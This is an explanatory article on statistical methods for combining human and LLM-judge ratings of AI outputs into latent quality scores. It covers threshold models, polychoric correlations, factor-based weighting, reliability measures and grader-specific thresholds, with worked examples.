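# Latent-variable models for combining human ratings of AI outputs into one quality score

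## Ratings, ordered categories and the idea of a hidden score

Developers use ratings to assess the quality of AI outputs. People grade a chatbot's answer, a summary or a translation, though often a large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, does the grading instead. A latent-variable model combines these grades statistically. It treats each grade as a rough measurement of the output's quality, which nobody observes directly, and uses the grades to estimate that quality, called the latent score. Most of these models come from psychology and educational testing, where researchers built them to score exams and attitude surveys.

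Four graders, whether people or LLM judges, may have the same opinion of a chatbot's answer but record it in different ways. One gives the answer 4 stars out of 5, another marks it "pass", a third sets a slider to 72 out of 100, and the fourth compares it with a second answer, B, and judges it better. Whether we can combine these grades into one number depends first on what each grade records.

### What the digits carry

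The usual vocabulary comes from Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, classified scales by asking how far one could change the numbers without losing anything. On a nominal scale the numbers are only names, and any swap will do so long as each class keeps a name of its own. An ordinal scale also has an order, so only changes that preserve the order are harmless. An interval scale has equal steps. One may stretch it and shift it, as in turning Celsius into Fahrenheit, but not bend it. (Ratio scales, such as length, add a true zero, which ratings lack.)

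Star ratings are ordinal, so they give the order of the categories but not the distances between them. This matters when ratings are averaged. If three graders give one summary 4, 4 and 4 stars and a more divisive one 3, 5 and 5, the divisive summary has the higher mean, 4.33 against 4. If the five categories are instead labelled 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, their order is the same, but the first summary now has the higher mean, 8 against 7. The median is more robust here, since it favours the divisive summary under both sets of labels. The labels 1 to 5 are no better justified than the alternative unless graders see the steps between categories as equal.

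The steps between adjacent points on a rating scale may not be equal. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) gives the example of a six-point scale for the fluency of machine-written text. Averaging these ratings assumes that "very disfluent" is as far from "disfluent" as "slightly disfluent" is from "slightly fluent", even though only the second step crosses from bad to good. This assumption is common. The paper cites a 2019 survey of language-generation research in which up to 84% of papers using Likert scales ("strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") treated them as interval data.

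A slider offers a hundred small steps in place of four big ones, but the small steps can still be unequal, and a 72 may not mean much by itself. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), four LLM judges scored on a 0–100 scale under two scoring protocols, with 10,368 ratings for each judge under each protocol. Changing the protocol moved the judges' mean scores by 22 to 46 points, depending on the judge, so subtracting the same constant from all the scores would not correct the difference. To interpret a 72, a reader needs to know who gave it and under what instructions. Sliders also fit Stevens's scheme badly because they have a floor and a ceiling, so even a simple shift can push a score out of range, as adding ten points to a 95 would. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) make this argument about percentages in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval,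 and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*.

Some grades have no order. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, annotators mark each AI answer for accuracy, score it from 0 to 3, and then assign it to one of 13 error types, such as "hallucinated" or "right category, wrong entity". The error type may be the most useful of the three grades to an engineer, but it is a nominal response, so its categories can't be ranked from worst to best until somebody decides which errors are worse.

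Scale type alone does not determine which statistics one may compute. Velleman and Wilkinson retell a story that the psychometrician Frederic Lord published in 1953, about a professor who sells numbered football shirts and is accused of selling freshmen unfairly low numbers. A statistician averages the numbers even though they are nominal, and is right to do so because the complaint is about their size. Stevens also allowed means on ordinal data "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to fruitful results, but he warned that they are inaccurate to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

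### The threshold model

If the steps may be unequal, one option is to estimate them. The threshold model begins with an account of how an ordinal rating comes about. A grader reads an output and forms an impression of its quality, y*, which can fall anywhere along a continuous line. The rating form has no room for such a value. So the grader divides the line at a few points, the thresholds, and reports the segment in which the impression falls. Five stars need four thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄, and the grader reports category k when

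τₖ₋₁ < y* ≤ τₖ,

where the lowest category has no lower limit and the highest no upper one.

If the thresholds are −1.5, −0.8, 0 and 1, impressions of 0.1 and 0.8 both fall between the third and fourth thresholds and become 4 stars. An impression of 1.1 becomes 5 stars, although it is much closer to 0.8 than 0.1 is. This rounding loses information in every rating, and the model is meant to recover some of it by combining many ratings.

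Impressions of the same output vary, so the model deals in probabilities. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial on ordinal models for psychologists, write the chance of category k as

P(Y = k) = Φ(τₖ − η) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − η).

Here η is the value around which impressions of the output scatter, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that lies below x. In their example, the thresholds on either side of category 2 are −1 and 1. When η is 0, the chance of a 2 is 0.84 − 0.16, or 68%. If η rises to 1, the chance of a 2 falls to 48% and the chance of a higher rating rises from 16% to 50%. Better outputs therefore get higher ratings, by an amount that depends on where the thresholds lie.

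The opening grades look less alien to one another in these terms.

| Grade | Type | What it records about the impression y* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 stars | ordinal | it lies between the grader's third and fourth thresholds |
| "Pass" | ordinal, two categories | it lies above the grader's only threshold |
| 72 on a slider | ordinal, perhaps close to interval | it lies in a narrow band, whose position depends on how the grader uses the slider |
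| "Better than B" | an order for one pair | it is higher than the same grader's impression of B |

One advantage of comparisons that the table does not show is that a strict grader and a lenient one with the same impressions will prefer the same answer, because no threshold is involved. But Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that a rater cannot use a comparison to indicate that both answers are bad. They treat comparisons and scores as imperfect observations of one latent ability, which makes pooling them conceivable.

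Not every ordinal rating fits this account. Some rubrics award a second point only when the output has already earned the first, and Bürkner and Vuorre recommend a different model, the sequential model, for responses reached in stages. Graders also don't always use the categories in the order printed on the form. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, most of them with five ordered responses. They fitted a relative of the threshold model, in which each threshold marks the point where a category becomes as likely as the one just below it. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were not in a consistent order, a sign that some middle categories were never the most likely response at any level of hatefulness. The plain threshold model would not have exposed this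 fault, because it assumes the categories are in order. The nine models still agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 would be perfect agreement), so good agreement is weak evidence that a rating scale works as its designer intended.

### Where the zero and the unit come from

We can't observe y*, so its units are arbitrary. If we multiply every number in the star example by 10 and add 50, the thresholds become 35, 42, 50 and 60, the impression of 0.8 becomes 58, and the output still gets 4 stars. We couldn't distinguish the two versions however many ratings we collected, so we have to choose a zero and a unit.

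The usual choice is a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, in slightly different forms. Howcroft and Rieser give the latent quality of a text a standard normal distribution. Bürkner and Vuorre set the standard deviation of the error to 1 and leave out the intercept (the constant term of a regression), because the data cannot determine both an intercept and the thresholds. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, a method for combining the ratings of several LLM judges, sets the variance of quality across outputs to 1. Ahn then converts the finished score back to the original rating scale by calculating the average rating the judges would give an output of that quality. This makes the score easier to read without changing the ranking.

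When latent scores are scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a score of 0.8 places an output 0.8 standard deviations above the average of the outputs in the model. Such an output may still be poor, because the average is 0 even when all the outputs are poor.

Distances on the hidden line, by contrast, come partly from the data and partly from the assumed distribution of impressions. With the thresholds above and normally distributed impressions, about 7% of outputs would get one star and about 16% would get five. A statistician who starts from those percentages and assumes a normal curve can work back to the thresholds of −1.5 and 1. A lopsided curve would give different thresholds for the same percentages.

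### Why graders disagree

When one grader gives an answer 4 stars and another gives it 3, the difference may be noise. Graders get distracted or tired, and the first might well have given a 3 on another day. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) classifies such lapses as random disagreement. Collecting more ratings is a good remedy, because random errors in both directions tend to cancel out.

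This does not help if the graders have different thresholds. If the second grader's thresholds are −1, −0.2, 0.9 and 1.8, an impression of 0.8 always becomes 3 stars. Ahn likewise notes that equal ratings from two LLM judges can indicate unequal quality. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) found marked differences among 15 trained people who had rated news summaries from 1 to 7 for OpenAI. Most of them seldom used the low end and gave many 7s. Three did not, and one of those three used mostly the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish acknowledge that the summaries given 7s may have been excellent, or the graders may have been unable to tell the levels apart.

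Graders disagree more deeply when they have different ideas of what they are rating. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimated how much weight 19 LLM judges gave to various attributes of an answer. All 19 gave correctness a positive weight, but Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy. If one answer is correct and follows instructions but is rather cold, and another is warm but strays from the request, those two judges may well rank them in opposite orders. Human annotators can have the same problem. The annotators in *CulturalRiddles* agreed on scores but much less on error types, for which kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was at most 0.41. The paper attributes this mostly to a guideline that left room for interpretation.

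These reversals can distinguish between the causes. If two graders have the same impressions and differ only in their thresholds, one may give two outputs equal ratings while the other rates them differently, but they can never rank them in opposite orders. Noise can occasionally cause a reversal, but a recurring one suggests that the graders have different ideas of quality, and adjusting thresholds won't remove it.

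Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein drew a similar map of human judgment in their book *Noise*. As *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) summarises it for cancer doctors, level noise is a constant difference between judges, such as one oncologist always outlining larger areas for radiation than another. Pattern noise is inconsistency over particular cases. The two add up as squares:

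system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

This scheme counts occasion noise, which comes from fatigue or time pressure, as part of pattern noise. The two are also hard to separate in practice when people rate AI outputs. If each grader rates each output only once, the effect of a passing mood can't be distinguished from a settled opinion in the data. Separating them requires repeat ratings by the same grader.

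### A correlation is not a score

The oldest threshold-based tools estimate correlations between hidden variables rather than quality scores. The polychoric correlation estimates how closely two hidden normal variables move together when each is visible only through an ordinal rating. The tetrachoric correlation is the version for two-category ratings, such as pass and fail. According to the manual page for Stata's *tetrachoric* command, the correlation between the hidden variables can be recovered, but their means and variances cannot.

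*Understanding Polychoric Correlation*, from the University of Virginia Library, draws 1,000 pairs of numbers from a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, then sorts the numbers in each column into five categories. Using only the categories, the software estimates the correlation as 0.497, close to the true value. But it estimates only the correlation and the eight thresholds between categories, not the original values of any particular pair.

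A high polychoric correlation between graders means that their impressions rise and fall together from output to output. It could be just as high if every output were bad. Scoring an individual output requires a further step, such as Ahn's, which calculates the output's expected quality under the model, given all its ratings. Correlations can inform this step because they help show which graders' ratings should get more weight.

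### Model, average or refuse

Bürkner and Vuorre recommend modeling the thresholds between rating categories when combining mixed grades into one number. Liddell and Kruschke recommend the same in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, and add that an analyst who treats ordinal ratings as plain numbers has no sure way to tell when this misleads. The advice depends on the assumption that one hidden quality underlies the ratings.

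Others would convert the grades to numbers and average them. Velleman and Wilkinson defend this kind of practice because statistics that Stevens's rules forbid have given meaningful and useful results in a wide range of cases. An average also needs no assumption about bell curves, and anyone can check it. If the steps between grades are roughly equal and every grader rates every output, averaging may lose very little information.

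The remaining advice is not to combine the ratings into one score. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates a grader's errors from the set of ratings that the grader would accept as reasonable, which can include more than one. If a grader accepts several, a form that allows only one choice loses part of the grader's opinion before any analysis begins. If one grader values empathy and another values obedience, combining their ratings requires weighting one quality against the other, which is a decision about what the system is for.

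## The case for latent scores: from polychoric correlations to one number

When graders report their impressions in coarse categories, the correlation between two graders' ratings depends on how well their impressions agree, how many categories the form offers, and where each grader puts the thresholds between categories. People who favour latent scores argue that only the agreement is evidence about quality, so they estimate the correlations between the impressions themselves, called polychoric correlations. From these they work out how closely each grader follows the underlying quality that all the graders' impressions reflect, and then calculate a score for each output from whatever grades it received.

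### Two graders and 600 answers

Suppose two graders mark the same 600 chatbot answers as pass or fail. They both pass 200 answers and both fail 200. They split on the other 200, with each grader passing 100 that the other fails. If we code a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between their marks is

(200 × 200 − 100 × 100) / (300 × 300) = 0.33.

Now apply the threshold model, and assume that the two sets of impressions are normally distributed. Each grader passes half the answers, so each threshold sits at the median, which is 0 on the standard scale. How often both impressions land above 0 then depends only on the correlation between them, ρ. If the impressions are unrelated, both graders pass a quarter of the answers, and if the impressions are identical, both pass half. In general,

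P(both pass) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π.

We can derive the formula geometrically by plotting each answer as a point, with one grader's impression on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. Correlated impressions form a tilted oval cloud, and the answers that both graders pass are in the upper right quarter of the plot. If we stretch the plot until the cloud is round, that quarter becomes a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(ρ). Because the cloud is round, the share of points in the wedge is its angle divided by 2π, the full circle.

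Both graders pass 200 of the 600 answers, or one third. That makes arcsin(ρ)/2π equal to 1/12, so arcsin(ρ) is π/6, or 30 degrees, and ρ is 0.50. This is the tetrachoric correlation, which the statistician Karl Pearson proposed in 1901. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Polychoric Correlation Coefficient* (Olsson, 1979) traces its history. There is no such simple formula when the thresholds are away from the median, so Pearson used a polynomial in ρ, with more terms needed for a better approximation. Computers now solve the problem directly. Olsson's figures imply a standard error of about 0.05 for 600 answers, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60.

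The tetrachoric correlation of 0.50 is preferable to the ordinary correlation of 0.33 because it distinguishes graders who agree moderately from graders who agree perfectly but have different standards. If two graders have identical impressions of every answer but differ in strictness, one might pass 540 of the 600 answers and the other 300, all of which the first also passes. The ordinary correlation between their marks is again 0.33, the highest possible with those pass rates, but their tetrachoric correlation rises towards 1.

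The size of the correction depends heavily on the number of categories. In *smartcor*, Harshvardhan and Ranjan (2026) simulated normal variables with a known correlation and cut them into categories. When the true correlation was 0.8 and each variable had two equally common categories, the ordinary correlation averaged only 0.59. With five categories, it fell short of the true value by about 0.05 for moderate to strong correlations. The tetrachoric and polychoric estimates averaged close to the true value in both cases, as expected when their assumptions hold. The correction therefore matters much more for pass/fail marks than for star ratings, at least when graders use the whole scale.

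### More than two categories

The polychoric correlation applies the same idea to larger tables. In 1918, A. Ritchie-Scott proposed splitting a large table into pass/fail tables in every possible way and averaging the resulting tetrachoric correlations. Karl Pearson and his son Egon offered simpler methods in 1922. Olsson's paper set out the maximum likelihood method that most software now uses. This method chooses the parameter values that make the observed table most probable.

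An example from the University of Virginia Library shows each step. The author simulated 1,000 pairs of impressions with a true correlation of 0.5 and sorted each impression into one of three categories. We can treat the results as two graders' ratings of 1,000 outputs on a scale from 1 to 3.

| | Grader B gives 1 | Grader B gives 2 | Grader B gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A gives 1 | 59 | 90 | 5 |
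| Grader A gives 2 | 98 | 499 | 81 |
| Grader A gives 3 | 5 | 95 | 68 |

The thresholds come from the row and column totals. Grader A gives 154 outputs (15.4%) a 1, and gives 83.2% either a 1 or a 2. On a standard normal curve, 15.4% of the area lies below −1.02 and 83.2% lies below 0.96, so these are A's estimated thresholds. The same calculation gives −0.99 and 1.02 for B. The simulation used −1 and 1 for both graders.

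With the thresholds in place, any value of ρ implies a probability for each cell of the table. Each cell corresponds to a rectangle on the plot of the two impressions. If A's thresholds are a₁, a₂ and so on, and B's are b₁, b₂ and so on, the probability of A giving category i and B giving category j is

πᵢⱼ = Φ₂(aᵢ, bⱼ) − Φ₂(aᵢ₋₁, bⱼ) − Φ₂(aᵢ, bⱼ₋₁) + Φ₂(aᵢ₋₁, bⱼ₋₁),

where Φ₂(a, b) is the probability that A's impression falls below a and B's falls below b, given ρ. The formula takes everything below and to the left of the rectangle's upper right corner, removes the strips to the left and underneath, and adds back the corner that it has removed twice. If ρ were 0, we would expect both graders to give a 1 to about 25 of the 1,000 outputs. If ρ is 0.46 we would expect 58, which is close to the 59 in the table.

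To use all nine cells, the program multiplies the count in each cell by the logarithm of that cell's probability and adds the results. This sum, the log-likelihood, is higher when ρ fits the table better. It is −1622.57 at ρ = 0.46 and −1622.34 at ρ = 0.47, and it peaks at −1622.14 when ρ is 0.492, which is the polychoric correlation.

This two-step procedure fixes the thresholds before it estimates the correlation. Olsson also derived a joint method, which adjusts the thresholds and the correlation together to make the whole table as probable as possible. The joint method is better in theory, but the practical difference is small. In the library's example, both methods give 0.492. Olsson compared them on 360 simulated samples of 500 pairs, and their results never differed by more than about 0.004. Welz, Mair and Alfons (2024) explain in *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation* that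 the two-step method saves computing time, but that the usual standard errors don't apply to its thresholds. The *Polychoric Correlation* page in the manual for the statistics program SAS describes a joint method that starts from the two-step thresholds.

The two-step method has an advantage when there are more than two graders. Joint estimation may give grader A slightly different thresholds when A is paired with B than when A is paired with C, even though A's ratings are the same in both pairs. The two-step method takes A's thresholds from A's own totals, so they stay the same as long as A's partners have rated the same outputs. Olsson points out that one could also estimate all the graders' correlations and thresholds in a single calculation.

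A larger table also makes it possible to test the model. Two pass/fail graders produce three independent proportions, and the model uses all three to find two thresholds and a correlation. It therefore fits any such table perfectly, so a perfect fit is not evidence for the model. A 3 × 3 table has eight independent proportions, and the model has only five unknowns, so it can fail to fit.

Extra categories make the estimate more precise too. Olsson calculated that with 500 pairs of ratings and a true correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.057 for two equally common categories and 0.038 for five symmetrically distributed ones. A team that records only pass or fail would need about 2.3 times as many outputs to match the precision of five categories. The gains shrink as more categories are added. In Harshvardhan and Ranjan's simulations with a true correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation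 of the estimates was 0.025 with three categories, 0.021 with five and 0.018 with nine.

Rare categories are a bigger concern. Olsson cites research from 1977 that found negligible bias in the tetrachoric correlation when every cell had an expected count of at least 5, though reliable standard errors seemed to need at least 10. Developers testing a good chatbot may not reach these counts. If two graders each fail 5% of 600 answers and their impressions are unrelated, the expected number of answers that both fail is only 1.5.

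Olsson reanalysed the replies of 329 people to nine attitude questions, each with five ordered answers. Some questions had very lopsided answers, and the differences between the ordinary and polychoric correlations were large. For one pair of questions, the ordinary correlation was 0.47 and the polychoric correlation was 0.73. For another pair, the figures were 0.54 and 0.66. An analyst who cared only about relative weights could ignore the correction if it raised every correlation by the same proportion, but here it changed which pair looked more closely related. Nobody knows the true correlations for these questions, so the example shows that the choice of method matters, but not that the polychoric figures are right.

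Olsson also shows that analysts who treat the category numbers as measurements may find too many hidden variables behind a set of ratings, especially when some ratings bunch at the top of the scale and others at the bottom. Suppose four graders have similar impressions of the outputs, but two pass nearly everything and two pass hardly anything. The ordinary correlations will be higher within each pair than between the pairs. An analyst could easily conclude that the lenient and strict graders are judging different kinds of quality, when they differ only in their standards.

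### One matrix for mixed formats

The graders in the examples so far all fill in the same form. The method can also combine different forms, because it correlates the impressions behind the ratings, and these don't depend on the form's format. The tetrachoric correlation is used for two pass/fail marks. The polychoric correlation is used for a pass/fail mark and a star rating, and it works just as well on a table with two rows and five columns. The polyserial correlation is used for a star rating and a slider. It estimates the correlation between a continuous measurement and the hidden variable behind an ordinal rating.

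The polyserial correlation corrects for lost detail in only one of the two variables. When a pass mark splits the answers in half, its correlation with a slider is only 0.80 times that of the impression behind the mark. If the marks correlate with the slider at 0.40, the impression correlates with it at about 0.50. The loss is much smaller for five stars, where the factor is 0.95 with the thresholds of −1.5, −0.8, 0 and 1 from the earlier star example. Olsson, Drasgow and Dorans (1982), in *The polyserial correlation coefficient*, compared a quick correction of this sort with a two-step and a full maximum likelihood estimate, and found that all three performed reasonably well in simulations.

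The polyserial correlation treats the slider's steps as equal and assumes that the scores follow a normal curve. Scores from a grader who gives almost everything 70, 80 or 90 fit that curve badly. An analyst can group the scores into ordered bands and use the polychoric correlation, which loses a little detail but doesn't assume equal steps.

A correlation matrix is a table of the correlations between every pair of graders. The University of Virginia Library estimated one for four simulated five-category variables whose true correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.7. With 1,000 cases, all six estimates were within 0.04 of the true values. When different pairs of graders have rated different outputs, the correlations may be inconsistent because they come from separate samples. If grader A's impressions have a correlation of 0.9 with B's, and B's have a correlation of 0.9 with C's, the correlation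 between A's and C's can't be lower than 0.62. A separate estimate may fall below this limit by chance, and the analyst then has to adjust the matrix before using it.

The judgment "better than B" does not fit into this matrix, since it describes two outputs at once, and nor do nominal responses.

### From correlations to weights

The usual bridge from the matrix to scores for outputs is the one-factor model. It assumes that each grader's impression, y*, is part shared quality and part something peculiar to that grader:

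y*ⱼ = λⱼθ + eⱼ.

Here θ is the output's quality, the latent score we want, and eⱼ covers grader j's private tastes and random errors. The impressions and θ all have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The grader's loading, λⱼ, is the correlation between that grader's impressions and the shared quality. A grader with a loading near 1 follows the shared quality closely, while one with a loading near 0 forms impressions that have little to do with it.

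If the graders' private parts are unrelated, two graders can agree only through θ, and the correlation between their impressions is the product of their loadings. This lets us work backwards. Suppose the polychoric correlations are 0.56 between graders A and B, 0.48 between A and C, and 0.42 between B and C. Multiplying the two correlations that involve A and dividing by the third leaves A's loading squared:

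0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64.

A's loading is therefore 0.8. Dividing 0.56 and 0.48 by 0.8 gives loadings of 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C. These estimates of the graders' quality come entirely from their agreement with one another, with no separate information about which answers are good.

With three graders, the model estimates three loadings from three correlations, so it again fits almost any data. It fails visibly only in odd cases. For example, if the correlation between B and C were 0.20 instead of 0.42, A's squared loading would be 1.34, which is impossible because a loading is itself a correlation and can't exceed 1. A fourth grader allows a proper test. If one shared quality explains all the agreement, the correlation between A and B times that between C and D must equal the correlation between A and C times that between B and D, apart from sampling error, because each product equals all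 four loadings multiplied together.

The loadings determine how much each grader should count. Suppose for a moment that we could see the impressions themselves. Dividing grader j's impression by λⱼ turns it into an estimate of θ, with an error variance of (1 − λⱼ²)/λⱼ². The best way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its error variance. After the algebra, each impression gets a weight proportional to

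λⱼ/(1 − λⱼ²).

For our three graders, the weights are 0.8/0.36 = 2.22, 0.7/0.51 = 1.37 and 0.6/0.64 = 0.94. Grader A's loading is only a third higher than C's, but A gets more than twice the weight because A's impressions contain much less noise.

Before seeing any grades, we expect an output to be average, and three noisy ratings are too few to discard that expectation entirely. To keep some of it in the final score, we divide the weighted sum by 1 plus the total of λⱼ²/(1 − λⱼ²), which gives a divisor of 4.30 here. An answer that A places one standard deviation above average, and that B and C rate as average, gets a latent score of 0.52. If C gives the higher rating instead, and A and B rate the answer as average, the score is 0.22.

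These weights are higher for graders who agree with each other, but agreement isn't always a sign of good judgment. If A and B both like long answers and C doesn't care about length, A and B's shared taste will raise the correlation between their ratings, and therefore their loadings. The model will then treat part of that taste as quality. It assumes that whatever the graders have in common is what the developer wants to measure, and you can't check that assumption from the correlations alone.

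### From grades to scores

In practice we see only the grades and not the impressions, so the weights above have nothing to multiply.

Replacing each pass with a typical value for the grader's impression gives too low a score when all three graders pass an answer. On a standard normal curve, the average of everything above 0 is 0.80, so a pass from a grader with a median threshold would count as 0.80. Applying the weights then gives the answer a score of 0.84, but the correct score under the model is 1.02. The shortcut ignores that each pass is also evidence about the other graders' impressions. If B and C also passed the answer, it is probably a good one, and A's impression was probably well above the threshold.

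The solution is to consider every possible quality and ask how likely each one makes the grades we actually have. For a given θ, the chance that grader j reports category k is

P(k | θ) = Φ((τₖ − λⱼθ)/√(1 − λⱼ²)) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − λⱼθ)/√(1 − λⱼ²)),

where τₖ and τₖ₋₁ are that grader's thresholds on either side of the category. This is the threshold model with the grader's loading built in. For an answer of average quality, with θ = 0, each of our three graders has a 50% chance of giving a pass, so the chance of three passes is 12.5%. For an answer with θ = 1, the chances are 91%, 84% and 77%, and the chance of three passes is 59%. Three passes are therefore strong evidence that the answer is better than average, though very high values of θ remain unlikely because few answers are that good.

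The latent score is the average of all possible values of θ, each weighted by how common it is and by how likely it makes the observed grades. Since θ is continuous, this average is a ratio of two integrals, which a computer approximates by summing over many closely spaced values of θ. Three pass/fail graders with thresholds at 0 can produce eight possible sets of marks.

| A (loading 0.8) | B (loading 0.7) | C (loading 0.6) | Number of passes | Latent score |
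|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | 3 | 1.02 |
| pass | pass | fail | 2 | 0.48 |
| pass | fail | pass | 2 | 0.32 |
| fail | pass | pass | 2 | 0.09 |
| pass | fail | fail | 1 | −0.09 |
| fail | pass | fail | 1 | −0.32 |
| fail | fail | pass | 1 | −0.48 |
| fail | fail | fail | 0 | −1.02 |

A plain count gives all answers with two passes the same score, but the latent score also depends on which grader failed the answer. An answer that only C fails scores clearly above average, while one that only A fails scores barely above average, because A's fail nearly cancels the passes of the two weaker graders.

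The same calculation handles mixed formats. A star rating contributes the probability of its interval, and a slider treated as continuous contributes the height of a normal curve at the reported value. If a grader skipped an answer, that grader's term drops out, and the score stays on the same scale with more uncertainty. An average of raw grades can't combine a pass with 4 stars until somebody decides how many stars a pass is worth.

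### Ordinal alpha and the reliability of real ratings

Developers will want to know how far they can trust the resulting number. Psychologists often answer this with Cronbach's alpha, which uses the correlations between ratings to estimate how much of the variation in a total score comes from something the ratings share rather than from noise. Alpha is normally between 0 and 1. In the 2000s Bruno Zumbo, Anne Gadermann and Cornelia Zeisser proposed calculating it from polychoric correlations instead of ordinary ones, a version now known as ordinal alpha. Ordinal alpha is usually higher than Cronbach's alpha because polychoric correlations are usually higher than ordinary ones.

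Chalmers (2018), in *On Misconceptions and the Limited Usefulness of Ordinal Alpha*, objects that ordinal alpha is a hypothetical reliability. It describes the total of raters' hidden impressions, which nobody has, rather than the total of their actual ratings. Chalmers compares it to the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliable a test would become with more questions. Ordinal alpha similarly predicts how reliable the ratings would become if the form had many more categories. That may help someone designing a new form, but Chalmers concludes that researchers should not use it in routine reports of reliability.

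Our three graders' polychoric correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42 give an ordinal alpha of 0.74. The ordinary correlations between their pass/fail marks are only 0.38, 0.32 and 0.28, which give an alpha of 0.59. A developer who used ordinal alpha to judge the reliability of the marks would be far too confident in them.

Supporters of ordinal alpha can point to simulations in which it came closer than Cronbach's alpha to the true reliability when ratings had few categories or were lopsided. But if "true reliability" in these simulations means the reliability of the hidden variables, this result is to be expected and doesn't answer Chalmers's objection. Ordinal alpha is still in use. *Identifying Learner Profiles Through Universal Screening*, a 2026 study of academic anxiety among Nepalese university students, reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.82 and an ordinal alpha of 0.88 for its 11-question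 scale. With 11 questions the gap is modest, but only Cronbach's alpha refers to the students' actual scores.

Categorical omega keeps the threshold model but describes the actual ratings. It uses the loadings and thresholds to calculate the share of variation in the summed ratings that the shared quality explains. *Reliability*, a note from Mplus for users of its statistics software, calls it a reasonable choice when ratings have few categories. For our three graders it is 0.60, close to ordinary alpha and well below ordinal alpha.

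The latent scores in the table above capture 58% of the variation in quality, and a simple count of passes captures 57%, so weighting the graders adds only one percentage point. A count works well in this example because all three graders have the same threshold, use the same form and mark every answer. If latent scores are worth the trouble, the benefit has to come mainly from messier data, where graders have different standards, use different forms or see different outputs.

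### A precedent from household surveys

Economists faced a similar problem earlier, when measuring household wealth. Surveys in poor countries often lack good income data, so researchers estimate wealth from what the interviewer can record. *polychoric, by any other 'namelist'* (Kolenikov, 2016) gives typical examples. One is an ordinal item for whether the floor is dirt, wood, or tile or cement. Others record whether the household has a television, a radio, a bicycle or a car. Stanislav Kolenikov wrote software in the early 2000s to combine such items into one score using their polychoric correlations.

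Many economists used a simpler method, which Deon Filmer and Lant Pritchett had popularised in 2001. They turned every category into a separate yes/no variable, such as "has a dirt floor" and "has a wooden floor", and then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the variables with the largest variance. But these variables are related by construction, because a household with a dirt floor can't also be recorded as having a wooden one. If three types of floor are equally common, any two of the yes/no variables have a correlation of −0.5, whatever the link between floors and wealth. Principal component analysis doesn't separate this correlation from real patterns, and the yes/no variables also leave out the fact that wood ranks above dirt.

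Kolenikov and Angeles (2009), in *Socioeconomic Status Measurement with Discrete Proxy Variables*, studied this procedure and compared it with alternatives in simulations. Polychoric correlations improved on it, but so did the much simpler step of keeping each item whole and numbering its categories in order, for example 1 for a dirt floor, 2 for wood and 3 for tile. For someone combining grades, this is good evidence against breaking an ordered scale into unrelated categories, but weaker evidence for using polychoric correlations instead of plain ordered numbers.

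The wealth indices also set their weights differently from the scores described above. They use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum with the most variance and doesn't account separately for the noise in each item. For our three graders' correlations, it would give weights in the ratio 1 to 0.96 to 0.91, which is close to a plain average. The one-factor model gives 1 to 0.62 to 0.42. Two analysts could therefore produce different scores from the same polychoric matrix, so a developer who reports a latent score needs to state how they chose the weights as well as how they estimated the correlations.

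## The case for giving each grader separate thresholds

A polychoric correlation needs two graders who have both rated many of the same outputs. Projects often lack this overlap, even when they collect plenty of ratings. *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) analysed a Florida mathematics test on which every student answer received six ratings from a pool of 38 graders. Under one grading arrangement, two of the graders had only 27 answers to a particular question in common. They used a five-category scale, so their joint table has 25 cells, with about one answer per cell. Graders overlap even less in OpenAI's summary ratings, where Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish counted 371 summaries rated by at least two of the 15 graders. If exactly two graders rated each of these summaries, the 105 possible pairs would have an average of three or four summaries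 each.

Defenders of latent scores therefore now mostly skip the correlation matrix. They model each rating as depending on the output and the grader who gave it, then estimate the parameters for all outputs and graders together. Two graders no longer need to have rated many of the same outputs, or any, as long as a chain of other graders connects them.

### What a 4 is worth

Suppose a strict grader gives 4 stars when their impression of an output falls between 0.5 and 1.5, a lenient grader gives 4 stars when it falls between −0.5 and 0.5, and both have a loading of 0.8. On a standard normal curve, the average of the values between 0.5 and 1.5 is 0.92, so a 4 from the strict grader implies an expected quality of 0.8 × 0.92, or 0.74. The average between −0.5 and 0.5 is 0, so a 4 from the lenient grader implies an expected quality of 0, which is average.

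A 5 from the lenient grader, which covers everything above 0.5, implies a quality of 0.91. If one output has a single 5 from the lenient grader and another has a single 4 from the strict one, their raw ratings differ by one star, but their latent scores differ by 0.17.

A difference in strictness between graders causes harm when different graders rate different outputs, or when somebody compares a rating with a fixed pass mark. It would matter little if both graders rated every output, because each output would then get one strict rating and one lenient one.

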